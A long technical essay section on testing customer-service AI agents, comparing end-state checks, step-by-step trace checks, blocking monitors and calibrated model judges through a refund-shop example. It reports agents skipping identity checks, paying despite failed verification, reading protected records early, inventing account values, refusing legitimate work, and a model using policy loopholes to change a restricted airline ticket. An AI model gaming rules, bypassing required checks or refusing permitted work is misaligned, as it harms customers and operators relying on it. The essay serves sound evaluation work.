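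4. A judge compares the final proxy state and the agent's messages with the scenario. It decides whether the agent reached the goal and, if not, whether the agent or the simulated customer was at fault.

The models simulating the tools invented information in 1.33% of runs. Chuang and colleagues also had people check 50 of the state tracker's updates, and 92% were correct. They report over 90% agreement between human experts and the judges. Agreement was lower on the most important verdict, whether the agent had reached the goal. Their appendix reports that two experts and the judge all agreed on this in only 82.7% of the conversations the experts reviewed. This measure is stricter because it also counts disagreements between the two experts, but it still leaves a fair number of verdicts in doubt.

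The choice of judge also affects the scores. GPT-5 reached the goal in 85.8% of runs in the original setup but 75.8% when Gemini 2.5 Pro acted as judge. The five agents compared ranked in the same order in both setups, and also when Gemini filled every supporting role. So a proxy state seems good enough for comparing two versions of an agent, as long as the judge stays the same, but a success rate of 85% shouldn't be taken literally.

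A proxy state also can't show when a tool's reply is false. If `issue_refund` reports success without paying, the state tracker still adds the refund, whereas a query to a real database would find no refund. The method makes sense while the tools are still under development or too numerous to imitate. The shop has only five tools, so it would probably do better to build a small test database.

### What the customer has to be told

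In case B, an agent that did nothing would leave the database in the correct end state, so the test must also check the agent's explanation to the customer.

*Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (2026) reports that in tau2-bench's airline and retail tasks, a run succeeds only if the database is right and the agent has conveyed all the essential information the customer needed, such as a flight time or a policy detail. Both checks follow fixed rules, which work well for facts that have one standard form. In case A, the test can search the agent's messages for "$80" or perhaps "80 dollars".

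The reason for a refusal is harder to find by searching, because the agent can phrase it in many ways. Barres and colleagues also allow natural language assertions, which are statements about the conversation such as "the agent diagnosed the cause of the issue". For case B, the assertion could be "the agent explained that the item must come back first", and a judge would decide whether it was true.

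In 252 of Hsu and Lu's runs, the task included statements for a judge to verify. In ten of those (4%), the database was right but the judge found a statement unmet, so checking the database alone would have passed them. These runs all used retail tasks, chosen partly because most of them required a change to the database. The share could be much higher for an agent that mostly answers questions.

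### Partial credit

An agent that identifies the problem and verifies the customer but then fails to issue the refund has done better than one that fails immediately. Anthropic recommends partial credit for such cases, so that scores can show an agent improving before it completes whole tasks. Developers can give each check a weight and require a minimum total score, require every check to pass, or combine the two.

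Weights need to be chosen carefully, because a weighted score can pass an unsafe run. Suppose the shop gives 30 points for checking the customer's identity, 50 for the correct refund and 20 for confirming it to the customer, with a pass mark of 70. An agent that does everything except the refund scores 50 and fails, while one that skips only the identity check scores 70 and passes, although it has broken the shop's policy and might have paid a stranger.

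Sun and colleagues avoid this by giving no partial credit. Each check returns 0 or 1, and the final score is their product:

*S* = *s*₁ × *s*₂ × … × *s*ₙ

A single zero makes the whole score zero. This is sensible here because the score is used to select good runs for training, and the only drawback of strictness is some discarded data. It is less helpful to a developer trying to find out why an agent fails.

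The developer can require every essential check for a pass and still report the result of each check separately. *MobilePA-Bench* (Zhu, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for phone assistants, shows why the separate results are useful. In some of its tasks, besides completing the request, the assistant must retrieve stored facts about the user and respect limits on its actions. Qwen-3.8-Max failed these additional requirements in 66 of 376 memory tasks, and met them but failed to complete the request in another 35. The two kinds of failure need different fixes, but a single success rate would combine them.

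### When the reference is wrong

Checking against a fixed reference state works only if its author knew every good outcome. In one of tau2-bench's airline tasks, a customer with a basic economy ticket wanted to fly two days later than booked. The airline's policy didn't allow changes to basic economy flights, so the reference outcome was a refusal. But the policy did allow any passenger to change cabin. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, the model found that it could upgrade the ticket, which lifted the restriction, and then change the flights. This would cost the customer more, but each step followed the written rules, and the benchmark still scored the run as a failure.

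Whether that was a false fail depends on what the airline wants, which can't be determined from the database. An airline that wants to sell upgrades might welcome the solution, but one that wants basic economy tickets to stay fixed would not. Anthropic's announcement calls the solution legitimate, though it adds that in other contexts a clever path around a constraint could count as gaming the rules. The system card, Anthropic's technical report on the model, is more critical. It describes the upgrade as a route to an outcome that the policy was meant to prevent, and reports a second loophole in which the model cancelled a booking and made a new one.

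Anthropic also ran its models on a corrected version of the airline tasks:

| Model | Original tasks | Corrected tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 70.1% | 87.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.0% | 77.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 63.0% | 77.9% |

The corrections covered several setup and grading problems, so the loopholes account for only part of the increase. Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 scored about the same on the original tasks but about ten points apart on the corrected ones, so the original scores would have misled a developer choosing between them. Similar errors had appeared earlier. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for the original tau-bench lists known problems in 24 of the 50 airline tasks.

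Supporters of end-state checks reply that a wrong reference is a bug that developers can fix. Anthropic submitted its corrections to the benchmark, and Sierra has since included many fixes from users in the airline, retail and telecom tasks. Developers can also fix the policy. When Anthropic's researchers stated explicitly that the airline wanted to prevent every way of changing a flight, the model stopped using the loopholes. A test of the agent's steps would have done no better here, because a test whose reference sequence ended in a refusal would also have marked the upgrade as a failure.

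These are good answers, but they depend on someone reading the failed runs. The refund agent could raise the same question if the shop gave it a tool for issuing store credit. In case B, it might give the customer $80 of credit while the item was still out. The policy restricts refunds but doesn't mention credit, and the reference state has no changes, so the run would fail. A developer who saw only "fail" would try to correct the agent, but the shop might instead need to rewrite its policy or accept a second end state.

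The identity check is a harder case for this view, because skipping it doesn't change the refund record. Supporters can answer that the state may include logs, and Anthropic's example of a test for a security fix looks for an entry in the security log. If `verify_identity` writes a log entry, a missing entry shows up in the end state. But an agent that pays first and verifies the customer afterwards leaves both records, so the test would also have to compare their times, which means testing the order of the agent's steps. Zhu and colleagues accept that one kind of evidence won't suit every task, so before running any model they decide for each task whether to check its tool calls, its final state or the assistant's behaviour. They use the final state where several routes are valid.

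## Third view: check each step the agent takes

The refund record in case A is the same whether or not the agent calls `verify_identity`. An agent that skips the call can therefore pass every time, even if it would also have paid a stranger. Developers who hold the third view want the test to check the trace and fail any run that skips the call.

*Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) describes an airline customer who asks to cancel a booking and says they made it that morning. The airline's policy allows cancellation within 24 hours. Some agents cancel without looking up the booking date, but the database still ends up correct because the customer was telling the truth. In a similar case, a clinic's customer claims to be a Gold member, and almost every agent calculates the price without checking the membership.

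An agent can also do harm before it reaches the end state. *DEPUTYBENCH* (Zhao and Lin, 2026) gives the example of an agent asked to pay a new recipient. The agent opens the recipient's confidential bank record, then discovers that the recipient failed verification and refuses to pay. The refusal is correct, but the agent has already read a record it had no right to open.

### From a valid call to an exact sequence

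The loosest check tests whether the tool in a single call exists and the arguments have the right types. It rejects a refund of "eighty" but accepts one of $8,000. A stricter check also tests the values. It can require the order number to match exactly and the amount to fall within a range, or allow a difference of one cent when the agent has to calculate a partial refund.

Checking argument values catches mistakes that other checks miss. In one task in *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of business agents, the agent called the right tool but asked for compatible products when the task required incompatible ones. The checks on the tool's name and the agent's reply passed, and only the argument check failed. Agents also invent values. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) reports an agent that sent money to the account "UNKNOWN_IBAN", which would pass a check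 that only requires a string. Barke and Murali (2026), in *Agents as Software*, suggest tracing each argument to something the agent had seen, such as the user's message or an earlier tool result.

The next checks cover the whole run. A test can require some calls and forbid others. In case A, it would require `issue_refund` for $80 on order 310 and forbid any refund on order 311. It can also compare the trace with a list of expected calls, in one of three ways:

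- Any order: every listed call appears, and extra calls are allowed.
- Relative order: the listed calls appear in the listed order, with extra calls allowed between them.
- Exact sequence: the trace contains the listed calls in the listed order and nothing else.

Suppose the list for case A is `get_order`, `verify_identity`, `check_policy`, `issue_refund`, `send_message`.

| What the agent did | Any order | Relative order | Exact sequence |
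|---|---|---|---|
| Made the five calls as listed | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Called `get_order` a second time | Pass | Pass | **False fail** |
| Read the policy first | Pass | **False fail** | **False fail** |
| Paid before checking identity | **False pass** | Fail | Fail |
| Never checked identity | Fail | Fail | Fail |

None of the three gets every row right. The second row also depends on the shop, because a second `get_order` is harmless here, but a shop that paid for each lookup might object. *AgentTrustCI* (2026), which describes trace tests that run whenever developers build their software, has a similar case in which an agent searches a catalogue before fetching a product. It lets the workflow's owner decide whether the extra search is acceptable.

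### Precision and recall over tool calls

Some developers prefer a score to a verdict. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that match the list, and recall is the share of the listed calls that the agent made:

precision = matching calls ÷ calls made

recall = matching calls ÷ calls listed

When the agent in case A looks up the order twice, it makes six calls. Five of them match the five on the list, so precision is 5/6, or 0.83, and recall is 5/5, or 1. Other runs of case A show how little these numbers reveal about safety:

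| What the agent did | Calls made | Matching calls | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Called `get_order` a second time | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Also refunded order 311 | 6 | 5 | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| Never checked identity | 4 | 4 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Paid before checking identity | 5 | 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The harmless lookup and the wrongful $80 refund get identical scores, and the agent that paid first gets a perfect score. Combining precision and recall into their harmonic mean, called F1, doesn't help, because the harmless run scores 0.91 and the run without an identity check scores 0.89. Averaged over many tasks, precision and recall can show that a new prompt has made an agent take unnecessary steps or skip required ones, but they are a poor basis for passing or failing a single run.

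### Rules about order

A rule can state the one thing that matters about the order and leave the rest open. Let *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ be the calls in a trace. The shop's identity rule is then:

for every *j*, if *t*ⱼ = `issue_refund`, there is an *i* < *j* with *t*ᵢ = `verify_identity`

This gives the right verdict on all five runs in the first table. An agent that makes no calls also passes, so case A still needs a check that the refund happened. *MANTRA* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) uses a single check that requires both calls to occur, in that order. That check would be wrong for case B, where it would fail an agent that correctly paid nothing.

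Checking that the steps happen in the right order isn't enough; the check also has to cover what the tools returned. *HANDBOOK.md* (2026), a benchmark of how well agents follow long policy documents, reports that agents frequently run a required verification and then act against its result. If `verify_identity` shows that the customer doesn't own the account and the agent pays anyway, the trace still satisfies the rule above.

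### A monitor for case B

Barke and Murali describe a monitor that does this, and their example happens to be a refund agent. The monitor keeps a list of facts that tool results have established. Before a risky call runs, it compares the call's preconditions with that list. A minimal version for the shop takes two functions:

```python
def learn(facts, call, result):
    # record only what a tool result has established
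    if call.name == "verify_identity" and result["verified"]:
        facts.add(("customer owns order", call.order))
    if call.name == "get_order" and result["returned"]:
        facts.add(("item is back", call.order))

def missing(facts, call):
    # list the preconditions that no result has established
    if call.name != "issue_refund":
        return set()
    needed = {("customer owns order", call.order),
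              ("item is back", call.order)}
    return needed - facts
```

Suppose the agent in case B does everything properly until it gives in to the customer and requests the refund:

| Tool call | Result | Facts about order 311 afterwards | Missing before the call |
|---|---|---|---|
| `get_order` | Item still with the customer | None | Nothing |
| `verify_identity` | Verified | Customer owns order | Nothing |
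| `issue_refund`, $80 | Blocked | Customer owns order | Item is back |

`learn` reads only tool results, so a customer's claim to have posted the item back isn't recorded as a fact. Each fact also applies to only one order, so verifying the customer for order 310 doesn't count as verification for order 311.

A fuller monitor would need two more features that Barke and Murali discuss. It would need to account for facts going out of date, since an availability check made early in a conversation may no longer justify booking a meeting at the end. It would also need to enforce limits that apply to the whole run. For example, two refunds of $50 on order 310 are each below its $80 price, but together they exceed it.

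### Scoring a finished run and blocking a live one

The same two functions can check the agent in tests or in production, but only the production check protects the $80. After a test, the test runner can replay the trace through them and fail the run if `missing` returns anything for a refund that went through. In production, the harness can call `missing` before each tool call and refuse to run any call that lacks a precondition.

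Blocking is most useful when the tool doesn't enforce the policy. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) gives the example of a cancellation tool that checks only whether the booking exists, so a cancellation that breaks the airline's policy goes through without an error. If the tool enforced the policy, a separate block would be redundant. The shop could put the return rule inside `issue_refund`, as Dai and colleagues would recommend, and use the monitor to confirm that the identity check took place if the refund tool can't.

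A mistaken rule in a test gives the developer a false failure to investigate, but one that blocks actions in production does more damage, such as stopping a customer from getting a refund they are owed. *Guardrails as Infrastructure* (Sigdel and Baral, 2026) compared five sets of rules in 225 runs with deliberately injected faults and misuse. The share of violations prevented rose from 0% with the loosest set to 68% with the strictest, while task success fell from 36% to 7%. Success was low even with the loosest rules, so the exact figures won't carry over to a working shop, but the size of the drop is a good reason to test a blocking rule on legitimate requests before using it. A flexible checker can have the same problem. *PolicyGuard* (2026), which uses a model to check proposed actions, reports a case in which the model required an agent to formally offer insurance that the customer had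 already declined.

*GuardianAgentBench* (2026) combines blocking with corrective feedback. When a call is blocked, the agent learns what was wrong with it, such as a missing user ID, and can try again up to a set limit.

An end-state check also misses errors that the monitor blocks. If the monitor stops the refund on order 311, the shop's records are correct and the check passes, even though the model tried to issue it. *CRM-Agent-Bench* records the attempted operation separately from its effect. The shop should do the same, because a rise in blocked attempts after a prompt change means the monitor is now the only thing preventing wrongful refunds.

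### What end-state scores missed

Several groups have used fixed code instead of a judge to measure steps from logs. Rabinovich and colleagues ran six models on 50 airline tasks from a corrected version of tau2-bench, four times each. For every call that changed the database, they replayed guard code that a language model had written from the airline's policy, and noted what the code looked up. They then searched the earlier trace for that lookup or another call that would have given the agent the same information. In 8% to 17% of successful runs that changed the database, depending on the model, the agent had skipped a lookup it needed.

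The result depends on the search code being right, so one of the researchers labelled about 400 runs by hand. Search code written by Claude Sonnet 4 matched all the labels. Code written by GPT-5.1-Codex raised many false alarms because it missed lookups the agents had made.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) applied a similar test to single calls instead of whole runs. In passing runs on 40 retail tasks, 80 of the 169 calls that changed the database (47%) were made without a required lookup, even with an earlier safeguard in place. With the paper's own method, which guides the agent through the whole workflow, 59 of 170 such calls (35%) lacked one.

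Zhao and Lin's study is the most informative because it covers recent models and shows how much the choice of check can affect a comparison. Each of their 100 tasks has two versions with the same request, which the company's records permit in only one of them. To succeed, an agent must complete the permitted version and do nothing forbidden in either. A program uses the server's log to score every tool call, including those that only read data.

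| Model | Success, counting forbidden reads | Success, ignoring them |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 6.2 Astra | 59.8% | 64.8% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 59.3% | 92.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 27.3% | 57.6% |

Gemini 4 Neon is the clear choice if a developer checks only final actions. It never took a forbidden action in the forbidden versions, but it read protected records too early in 34% of them. Astra's main fault was refusing legitimate work. Across all 11 model configurations, there were 1,115 violations in the forbidden versions. Of these, 78% were premature reads, and only 9% were wrong decisions by an agent that already had the evidence it needed.

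These shares partly reflect the choice of tasks. In 42 of the 100 tasks, reading a record could itself be a violation, and Zhao and Lin used trial runs of models to decide which tasks to keep. They also wrote a separate set of tasks and finalized it before running any model. On the 12 of those tasks that restricted reading, naming the required checks in the prompt raised the four tested models' success rates from between 31% and 86% to at least 97%. The agents could follow the rules but had not anticipated them, and a final score alone wouldn't have shown that such a simple change to the prompt would help.

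### Finding the step that failed

When an agent fails case A, the refund record shows only that $80 didn't reach the customer. The developer still has to find out whether to change the prompt, a tool or the model. Hsu and Lu wrote a program that reads the log of a failed run and labels the point where it stopped. Applied to the refund agent, their five labels would be:

| Label | What happened in case A |
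|---|---|
| Never requested | The agent didn't try to look up the order |
| Requested but not obtained | It tried, but never got the order's details |
| Obtained but not delivered | It had every fact it needed and issued no refund |
| Delivered but incorrect | It refunded $8 |
| Correct but unconfirmed | It made the right calls, but the run still failed |

Hsu and Lu used the labels to compare two ways of arranging the same 18 retail tasks. When the agent held all the tools itself, 36 of 216 runs failed, and in 23 of those it had the information but acted incorrectly. When six simulated colleagues held the tools and information between them, 118 runs failed. In 94 of these the agent never tried to change anything, usually because it had asked for a fact and not received it. The first group of failures calls for work on how the agent acts, and the second for work on how it gets information.

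The labels show where a failure happened but not why. An agent may lack a fact because it asked badly or because the simulated colleague answered badly, and the log reader can't tell which.

Anand and colleagues got a similar kind of diagnosis from individual checks. They ran six models five times on each of 285 tasks with written procedures, and 10,895 checks failed. In 76% of these, a call that the check depended on was missing or had the wrong arguments. A developer with little time should therefore probably write checks for required calls before writing elaborate rules on order.

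### Do step checks make brittle tests?

Anthropic is right to object to fixed sequences, since the exact sequence in the first table fails two good runs out of three. But Anthropic's own sample test for a refund agent requires a call to `verify_identity` and a refund of no more than $100, without prescribing their order. Both sides accept some checks on steps, and tests can meet the objection by constraining only what policy or safety requires.

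Sun and colleagues offer a helpful way to decide what that is by distinguishing three reasons why one tool call might come before another. Some calls need permission that an earlier call grants, as when a customer must log in first. Some need data that an earlier call returns. Others merely tend to come later, as when people view an item before adding it to a basket. The shop should write an ordering rule for the first kind but not for the third. The second kind rarely needs a rule, because an agent that hasn't seen an order number would have to invent one, and tracing the arguments would catch that.

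Narrow rules can still be wrong. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* describes a rule that required an agent to verify a chat channel before archiving it. Only one tool call counted as verification, so the rule flagged an agent that had checked the channels another way. Rabinovich and colleagues reduce this problem by accepting any call that supplies the same information. Anand and colleagues look for overly strict checks with a solver, a program that searches for cases satisfying a set of logical conditions. The solver searches for a run that follows the written procedure but fails only one check, which suggests that this check may be too strict.

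The totals also depend on which rules a test enforces. Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, found violations in 27% to 78% of the successes reported on tau-bench, using a broad definition that included how the agent dealt with the customer. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), which uses AI to check traces, found 723 violations in one set of successful runs. In 449 of them, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which broke the written protocol but would probably matter little to a shop.

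The remaining disagreement is about runs like the one that opened this section, where the agent skips the identity check and the customer turns out to be genuine. Someone who prefers end states can reply that the shop should add a test where an impostor makes the same request. An agent that never checks can't tell the two customers apart, so it will either pay the impostor or turn away the real customer, and either mistake will appear in the refund records. Zhao and Lin's paired tasks work this way, with a read or an action counted as a violation only if the records forbid it, whether or not the agent checked first.

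This is a good answer when the shop verifies identity only to avoid wrongful refunds, and it spares the shop from writing rules about the order of steps. It doesn't work if the shop has promised its bank or an auditor that it will verify every customer, because then each skipped verification is a breach. It also works only in tests, because a real customer doesn't come with a matching impostor. To check live conversations, a shop has to look at whether the agent called `verify_identity` before it paid the refund.

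## Fourth view: have a model judge the output against written criteria

In case B, the agent can make every required call, leave the refund records untouched and still send a useless message. "I'm sorry, I can't process this request" is a correct refusal, but it doesn't tell the customer that they have to return the item first. A keyword search can't reliably find that explanation, since the agent can word it in many ways.

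Much of what people want from an agent is hard to write as code for the same reason. Anthropic's sample test for a refund agent checks whether the agent showed empathy and explained the resolution clearly. For agents that write research reports, Anthropic suggests checking whether the sources support each claim and whether the report covers the key facts. Developers who hold the fourth view write such requirements as criteria and have a model judge apply them. Each criterion becomes a custom metric, a score developers define for their own application. A set of criteria is called a rubric.

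Few of these developers want a model to judge everything. Anthropic recommends using code wherever it works. In case B, code should still check that no money moved.

### Writing a custom metric

The work starts with real outputs. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures a good start. Suppose a developer at the shop reads 30 refusals and finds two recurring faults. Some messages give no reason, and others promise things the shop never offered, such as a refund within 24 hours of the parcel's arrival. Labeling these faults "missing reason" and "unsupported claim" is more useful than labeling both "bad message" because each name points to a different fix.

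The developer then turns each fault into a question with a yes-or-no answer and adds examples:

| | Reason given | Claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| Criterion | Does the message say that the item must come back before the shop can refund it? | Do the tool results support everything the message says about the order and the policy? |
| Passes | "We can refund order 311 once the item is back with us." | "We can refund order 311 once the item is back with us." |
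| Fails | "I'm sorry, this order isn't eligible for a refund." | "You'll have your $80 within 24 hours of our receiving the item." |
| Unknown | The message breaks off partway through | The trace has no result from `check_policy` |

The promise of $80 within 24 hours passes the first criterion because it makes clear that the item must be returned. If the model were asked only whether the message is good, its answer would not show what is wrong with the message.

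In code, the first criterion might look like this:

```python
REASON_GIVEN = """
Does the message say that the item must come back before the
shop can refund it? Judge nothing else, including tone.

PASS: "We can refund order 311 once the item is back with us."
FAIL: "I'm sorry, this order isn't eligible for a refund."

Think it through first. Then write PASS, FAIL or UNKNOWN on the
last line. Use UNKNOWN if the message doesn't let you decide.
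"""

def reason_given(message):
    reply = ask_judge(REASON_GIVEN + "\nMessage: " + message)
    verdict = reply.strip().rpartition("\n")[2]  # the last line
    return {"PASS": 1, "FAIL": 0}.get(verdict)   # None: ask a person
```

The judge reasons before it gives a verdict because, according to Anthropic, this improves grading, especially on complex questions. The code then discards the reasoning. The judge can answer "unknown" when it lacks information, instead of making something up.

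Some evidence supports judging each criterion separately. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites a study of essay scoring and instruction following in which examples, added context and a separate call for each criterion tended to bring model judges' assessments closer to people's, while more complex rubrics tended to move them further away. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), which tested models as essay graders, found that separate calls halved the "halo" effect, the tendency for one overall impression to influence every score.

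The effect can be large for agents. In *What is Your Agent's GPA?*, Jia, Huang and colleagues (2025) used specialized judges that each checked a trace for one aspect, such as the quality of the plan or the tool calls. Together, the judges found 267 of the 281 errors (95%) that people had labelled in research agents' traces, while a single all-purpose judge found at most 154 (55%). Part of the gap may come from the labelled examples in the specialized judges' prompts. Using more judges also produces more false alarms. Depending on the judge, 37% to 88% of the flagged errors matched a labelled one, although some of the others were real errors that the annotators had missed.

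### Criteria change as people grade

The shop's developer settled on two criteria after 30 messages, but it often takes longer. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) describes how nine developers wrote checks for a program that picked out well-known people and organizations from tweets. Five of them wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two had required every extracted name to be a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most were.

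Developers could disagree about what even a simple rule meant. All nine wanted no hashtags in the output, but one wanted the program to ignore "#Nike", while another wanted it to report "Nike" without the symbol. Both received the same check, which tested for the "#" character and suited only the second developer.

The study calls this "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they discover many of their criteria by grading. One developer who had skipped straight to choosing criteria regretted it, and said the tool should make everyone read at least 20 examples first.

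Nine developers is a small sample, and the models they used are now old. But the finding is mainly about people, so there is little reason to think that better models have removed the problem. The finding also means that labels go out of date. If the shop's developer decides after grading 60 messages that a refusal should also explain how to return the item, somebody has to grade those 60 again.

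Later work has tried to automate the refinement. *Agreement Without Alignment* reports that clarifying rubrics without human labels made judges agree more with one another but not with people. Jia and colleagues had more success using a program to rewrite the judges' prompts and testing against errors that people had labelled. On coding agents' traces, the share of logical errors that the judge found rose from about 50% to 83%. The human labels probably made the difference, since judges can agree on the wrong reading of a criterion.

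### Evaluations that agents write

Some developers want an agent to create the whole evaluation. *An Empirical Study of Automating Agent Evaluation* (Zhou, Woo and colleagues, 2026) gave coding assistants the source code and traces of 20 agents and required them to choose the metrics and write the code to compute them.

Without special guidance, the assistants tended to write too many metrics. When they planned first, they averaged 12 per agent, and many of these measured things like response time instead of success. The code was often worse than the plan. In one case, the plan was to have experts rate outputs from 1 to 5, but the code only searched for keywords. Another program scored travel itineraries by looking for 30 action verbs, so "the museum was closed" scored as well as a detailed plan for a visit.

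Zhou and colleagues then gave the assistant written procedures, code templates and up-to-date documentation. This raised the share of evaluations that ran and produced meaningful results on the first attempt from 30% to 65%. With a single prompt and no tools, the share was 17.5%. Experts preferred the guided version to the unguided one in 79.5% of comparisons. Nine of the 14 remaining failures had the same cause, a missing function that takes about three lines to add. These assistants used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a current model would probably do better.

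A result is meaningful here if it uses real traces and doesn't, for example, score every run zero, but it can still be wrong. An agent can save the shop a lot of typing, but someone there still has to compare the model's verdicts with human ones.

### Combining the scores

A weighted score can pass a run that breaks the shop's policy, as it did for the agent that skipped the identity check. Good marks from a judge can hide a violation in the same way. Suppose the shop uses four checks in case B, each worth a quarter of the score, and passes any run that scores at least 0.7:

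- Policy: the shop's records show no refund on order 311 (code).
- Reason: the message says that the item must come back first (judge).
- Support: the tool results support the message's claims (judge).
- Tone: the message is polite (judge).

One agent gives in to the customer, pays the $80 and writes, "Items have to come back before we can refund them, but I've made an exception and sent you $80." The message states the rule, matches the tool results and is polite, so it passes all three of the judge's checks.

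| What the agent did | Policy | Reason | Support | Tone | Score | Threshold of 0.7 | Threshold, policy required |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refused and explained politely | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | Pass | Pass |
| Refused and explained rudely | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | Pass | Pass |
| Made an exception and paid $80 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.75 | **False pass** | Fail |

With four equal checks, a threshold of 0.7 means that any three are enough. Raising it to 0.8 would catch the wrongful refund, but it would make every check compulsory, including tone. The shop can instead require the policy check and average the rest in as before:

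pass = (policy = 1) and (score ≥ 0.7)

One developer in *Who Validates the Validators?* also wanted to separate criteria where some failures are acceptable from those that "must absolutely pass". The shop might add the support check to its compulsory list, because a promise it never made can also cost it money.

Some tests require a run to meet every criterion. *MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for agents that work with images, passes a run only if a judge accepts it on all five. It also reports a partial-credit score for how closely the end state matches the expected one. Claude 4.5 Opus and GPT-5.4 with a medium reasoning budget had similar partial-credit scores, 0.85 and 0.81. But Opus passed 49% of the tasks and GPT-5.4 only 36%, which matters to anyone who needs the whole task done.

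Requiring a run to pass every criterion also compounds the judge's mistakes. If the judge wrongly rejects 5% of good work on each of five criteria, and the mistakes are independent, it will fail about 23% of perfect runs (1 − 0.95⁵). This is a good reason to keep the list of required criteria short.

### Calibrating the judge against people

Because a judge makes mistakes, the share of outputs it accepts usually differs from the share that are good. Calibration measures those mistakes. People label a sample of outputs without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the developer then runs the judge on the same sample. Suppose the shop does this with 100 refusal messages:

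| Human label | Judge accepts | Judge rejects |
|---|---|---|
| 50 good messages | 45 | 5 |
| 50 bad messages | 10 | 40 |

The judge's sensitivity, the share of good messages it accepts, is 45/50 = 0.90. Its specificity, the share of bad messages it rejects, is 40/50 = 0.80.

These two numbers are enough to correct a pass rate. Let *θ* be the true share of good messages and *p* the share that the judge accepts. The judge accepts 90% of the good messages and 20% of the bad ones, so:

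*p* = 0.90*θ* + (1 − 0.80)(1 − *θ*)

*p* = (0.90 + 0.80 − 1)*θ* + (1 − 0.80)

*θ* = (*p* + 0.80 − 1) ÷ (0.90 + 0.80 − 1)

If the judge accepts 76% of new messages, the corrected pass rate is 0.56 ÷ 0.70, or 80%. We can check this with 1,000 messages. If 800 are good, the judge accepts 720 of those and 40 of the 200 bad ones, which makes 760, or 76%.

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this formula in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to judges and point out that the raw score can be too high or too low. With the shop's judge, it is too low when more than two thirds of the messages are good and too high when fewer are. If the share of good messages rose from 30% to 80%, the share the judge accepts would rise only from 41% to 76%.

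The correction can change a published result substantially. Ma and colleagues compared their judge with human labels on 100 runs. The judge passed 2 of the 56 runs that people had failed, and failed 12 of the 44 that people had passed. They conclude that their reported success rates are lower bounds. The correction would raise Claude 4.5 Opus's success rate from 49% to about 65%, provided the judge has the same error rates on Opus's runs as on the labelled ones.

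The corrected number is still uncertain, mostly because the labelled sample is small. If the shop's 76% comes from 1,000 messages, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval of about 70% to 94%. Labelling more messages would narrow that interval, while judging another million would hardly change it. Labels on good messages would help most, because the judge's mistakes on those matter most when most messages are good. For a set of 100 labelled messages, Lee and colleagues' rule gives a split of roughly 70 good and 30 bad.

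The shop could also skip the judge and have people grade 100 randomly chosen messages. If they passed 80, the interval would be about 72% to 88%, which is narrower than the judge's. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better. None was accurate enough to beat using the human labels directly, although a judge did on another benchmark. A mediocre judge may therefore add little when estimating a single pass rate. It is more useful for giving a verdict on every message, so that the developer knows which ones to read, and it can be run again after small changes without new labels.

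### When the correction fails

The formula depends on three assumptions:

- The judge does better than chance, so sensitivity and specificity add up to more than 1.
- The judge makes mistakes at the same rates on new outputs as on the labelled ones.
- The human labels are right.

The share of good outputs doesn't have to be the same in both sets. The shop could label 50 good and 50 bad messages even though most of its messages are good, because it measures the two error rates separately.

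A weak judge makes the corrected rate unstable. For example, with a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.50, the denominator is 0.10, so a one-point change in the observed pass rate moves the corrected rate by ten points. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) reports a better case. GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from reviews of scientific papers were similar, with a sensitivity of 0.87 and a specificity of 0.97 on 164 labelled pairs. That gives a denominator of 0.84, so a one-point change would move the corrected rate by only about 1.2 points.

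If the formula returns a value below 0% or above 100%, the judge most likely no longer behaves as it did on the labelled messages. The shop's judge should accept between 20% of messages, if all are bad, and 90%, if all are good. If it suddenly accepts everything, the formula returns 114%.

Comparing two agents is riskier, because the judge may make different mistakes on each. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compares two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma's true score was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's, but a judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with one shared set of error rates widened that gap to 33 points. The judge was much worse at grading Gemma's answers, and the correction's denominator was 0.09 for Gemma and 0.38 for Qwen.

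Calibrating separately for each model removed the false confidence, but the interval then ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. Another method, which starts from the human-labelled average and uses the judge only to adjust it, correctly showed Gemma ahead but put its lead at about 15 points. Fiedler advises weakening the claim in such cases instead of choosing the most favourable estimate.

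If a prompt change makes the shop's agent write longer, more confident messages, the judge may accept more of the bad ones. The developer should label some messages from both versions before trusting the judge's comparison of the two.

### Biased judges

Critics of this view point out that judges favour some outputs for reasons unrelated to quality, such as having written them. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tested whether yes-or-no criteria prevent this bias, using criteria that a program could verify, and found that they don't. When an output failed a criterion, a judge could be more than 50% more likely to wrongly pass it if the output was its own. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, the bias shifted scores by up to 10 points. Combining several judges reduced the bias but did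 not remove it.

Judges also differ in strictness. *LLM Judges as Raters* found that two models whose scores tracked human scores equally well could still differ by up to 219 points out of 1,000 on the same essays. Averaging repeated calls to one judge made its scores more stable but no more accurate.

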